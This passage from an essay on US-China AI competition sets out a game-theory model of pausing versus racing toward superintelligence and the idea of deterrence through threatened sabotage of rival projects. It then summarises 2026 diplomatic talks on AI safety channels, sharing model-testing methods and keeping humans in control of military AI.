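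| Frontrunner's chance of winning if both choose alike | Frontrunner, if the laggard pauses | Frontrunner, if the laggard races | Laggard, if the frontrunner pauses | Laggard, if the frontrunner races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 73% | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| 88% | Any | 1.4 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

If the states are level in the race and a catastrophe is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad as winning is good, they are in a stag hunt, where each will pause only if it trusts the other to pause too. Above that range both pause without needing trust, and below it both race. A larger gap between them makes the frontrunner more willing to pause, but the laggard has to fear a catastrophe more before it will join, so the laggard is the main obstacle to a joint pause.

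Suppose the frontrunner has an 88 percent chance of winning and C is 2. It pauses anyway, and the laggard races, raising its own chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. The laggard gains about 0.09 and the frontrunner loses about 0.37. In principle, then, the frontrunner could pay the laggard to pause and both would be better off, if each could trust the other to keep the bargain.

A smaller advantage for the winner also helps. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the laggard's threshold in this example drops from 3.6 to 2.2. Roussel and colleagues add that uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence favours a pause. Their formula doesn't quite show this, because it assumes that one of the two states always wins. Instead, σ measures how much the outcome depends on something other than the lead.

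Other assumptions limit the result. The model assumes that even when both states pause, one of them eventually builds superintelligence safely, so it describes a careful race better than a permanent ban. It also assumes that the states choose only once and that the loser stops trying after the winner succeeds. The 15 percent risk is a rough estimate based on surveys of researchers.

Governments' beliefs about C matter more than its true value. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing, citing polls, expert statements and the new government institutes for AI safety. Most of that evidence concerns researchers and the public rather than the leaders who would have to agree to a pause.

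### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

States might also restrain each other without an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a system called mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. If one state seemed about to achieve dominance through AI, its rivals would disrupt the project, covertly if possible and with military force as a last resort. Every state would expect this, so none would try to achieve dominance. The threat lowers T in the matrix because racing alone no longer brings victory.

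The main objection is that such a threat could start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that as AI projects become better protected, milder forms of disruption may stop working, leaving a military strike as the only option. One side could then attack because it wrongly believed its rival was close to success. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a nuclear power would attack another over research that still looked harmless, though it might if it saw AI rapidly improving itself. The threat may therefore be hard to believe early on and most dangerous late, when both sides have little time to check what is happening.

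The arrangement probably wouldn't last either, because better algorithms may eventually let states build advanced AI without large, conspicuous data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still don't reject it, since an unrestrained race could also lead to war and a delay would give safety research more time.

### What Washington and Beijing have said and agreed

Under Amodei's plan, Chinese developers would probably start as outsiders, although he says its steps need not happen strictly in order. In his essay, he also warns that a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger" and calls for continued limits on chip sales.

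The Chinese and US governments rejected the plan for opposite reasons. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, according to KPBS. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for containing China. Trump said that efforts to slow AI development were part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

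The United States and China have nevertheless begun to talk. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September, CBS News reported that they would create a channel for AI safety (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

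Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. That same day, Trump told the other leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi has called for open international cooperation, and in July he described AI development as a "symphony" that no country should perform alone.

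None of the announced measures limits how fast either country develops AI. A country loses little by sharing test methods and reporting incidents, even if the other does less, so the two governments can cooperate on these while still competing. Bessent said the agreement on military decisions had nothing to do with competition, and that American companies needed to keep their lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models.

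Modest agreements may still make harder ones easier to reach. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the consultant George Chen said the United States and China might start with something easy, such as farm trade, to build trust before taking on AI and chips. An incident channel could also build trust if each government used it to report its own failures, and those reports would give the other side better evidence of the danger. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with chip controls still in dispute.
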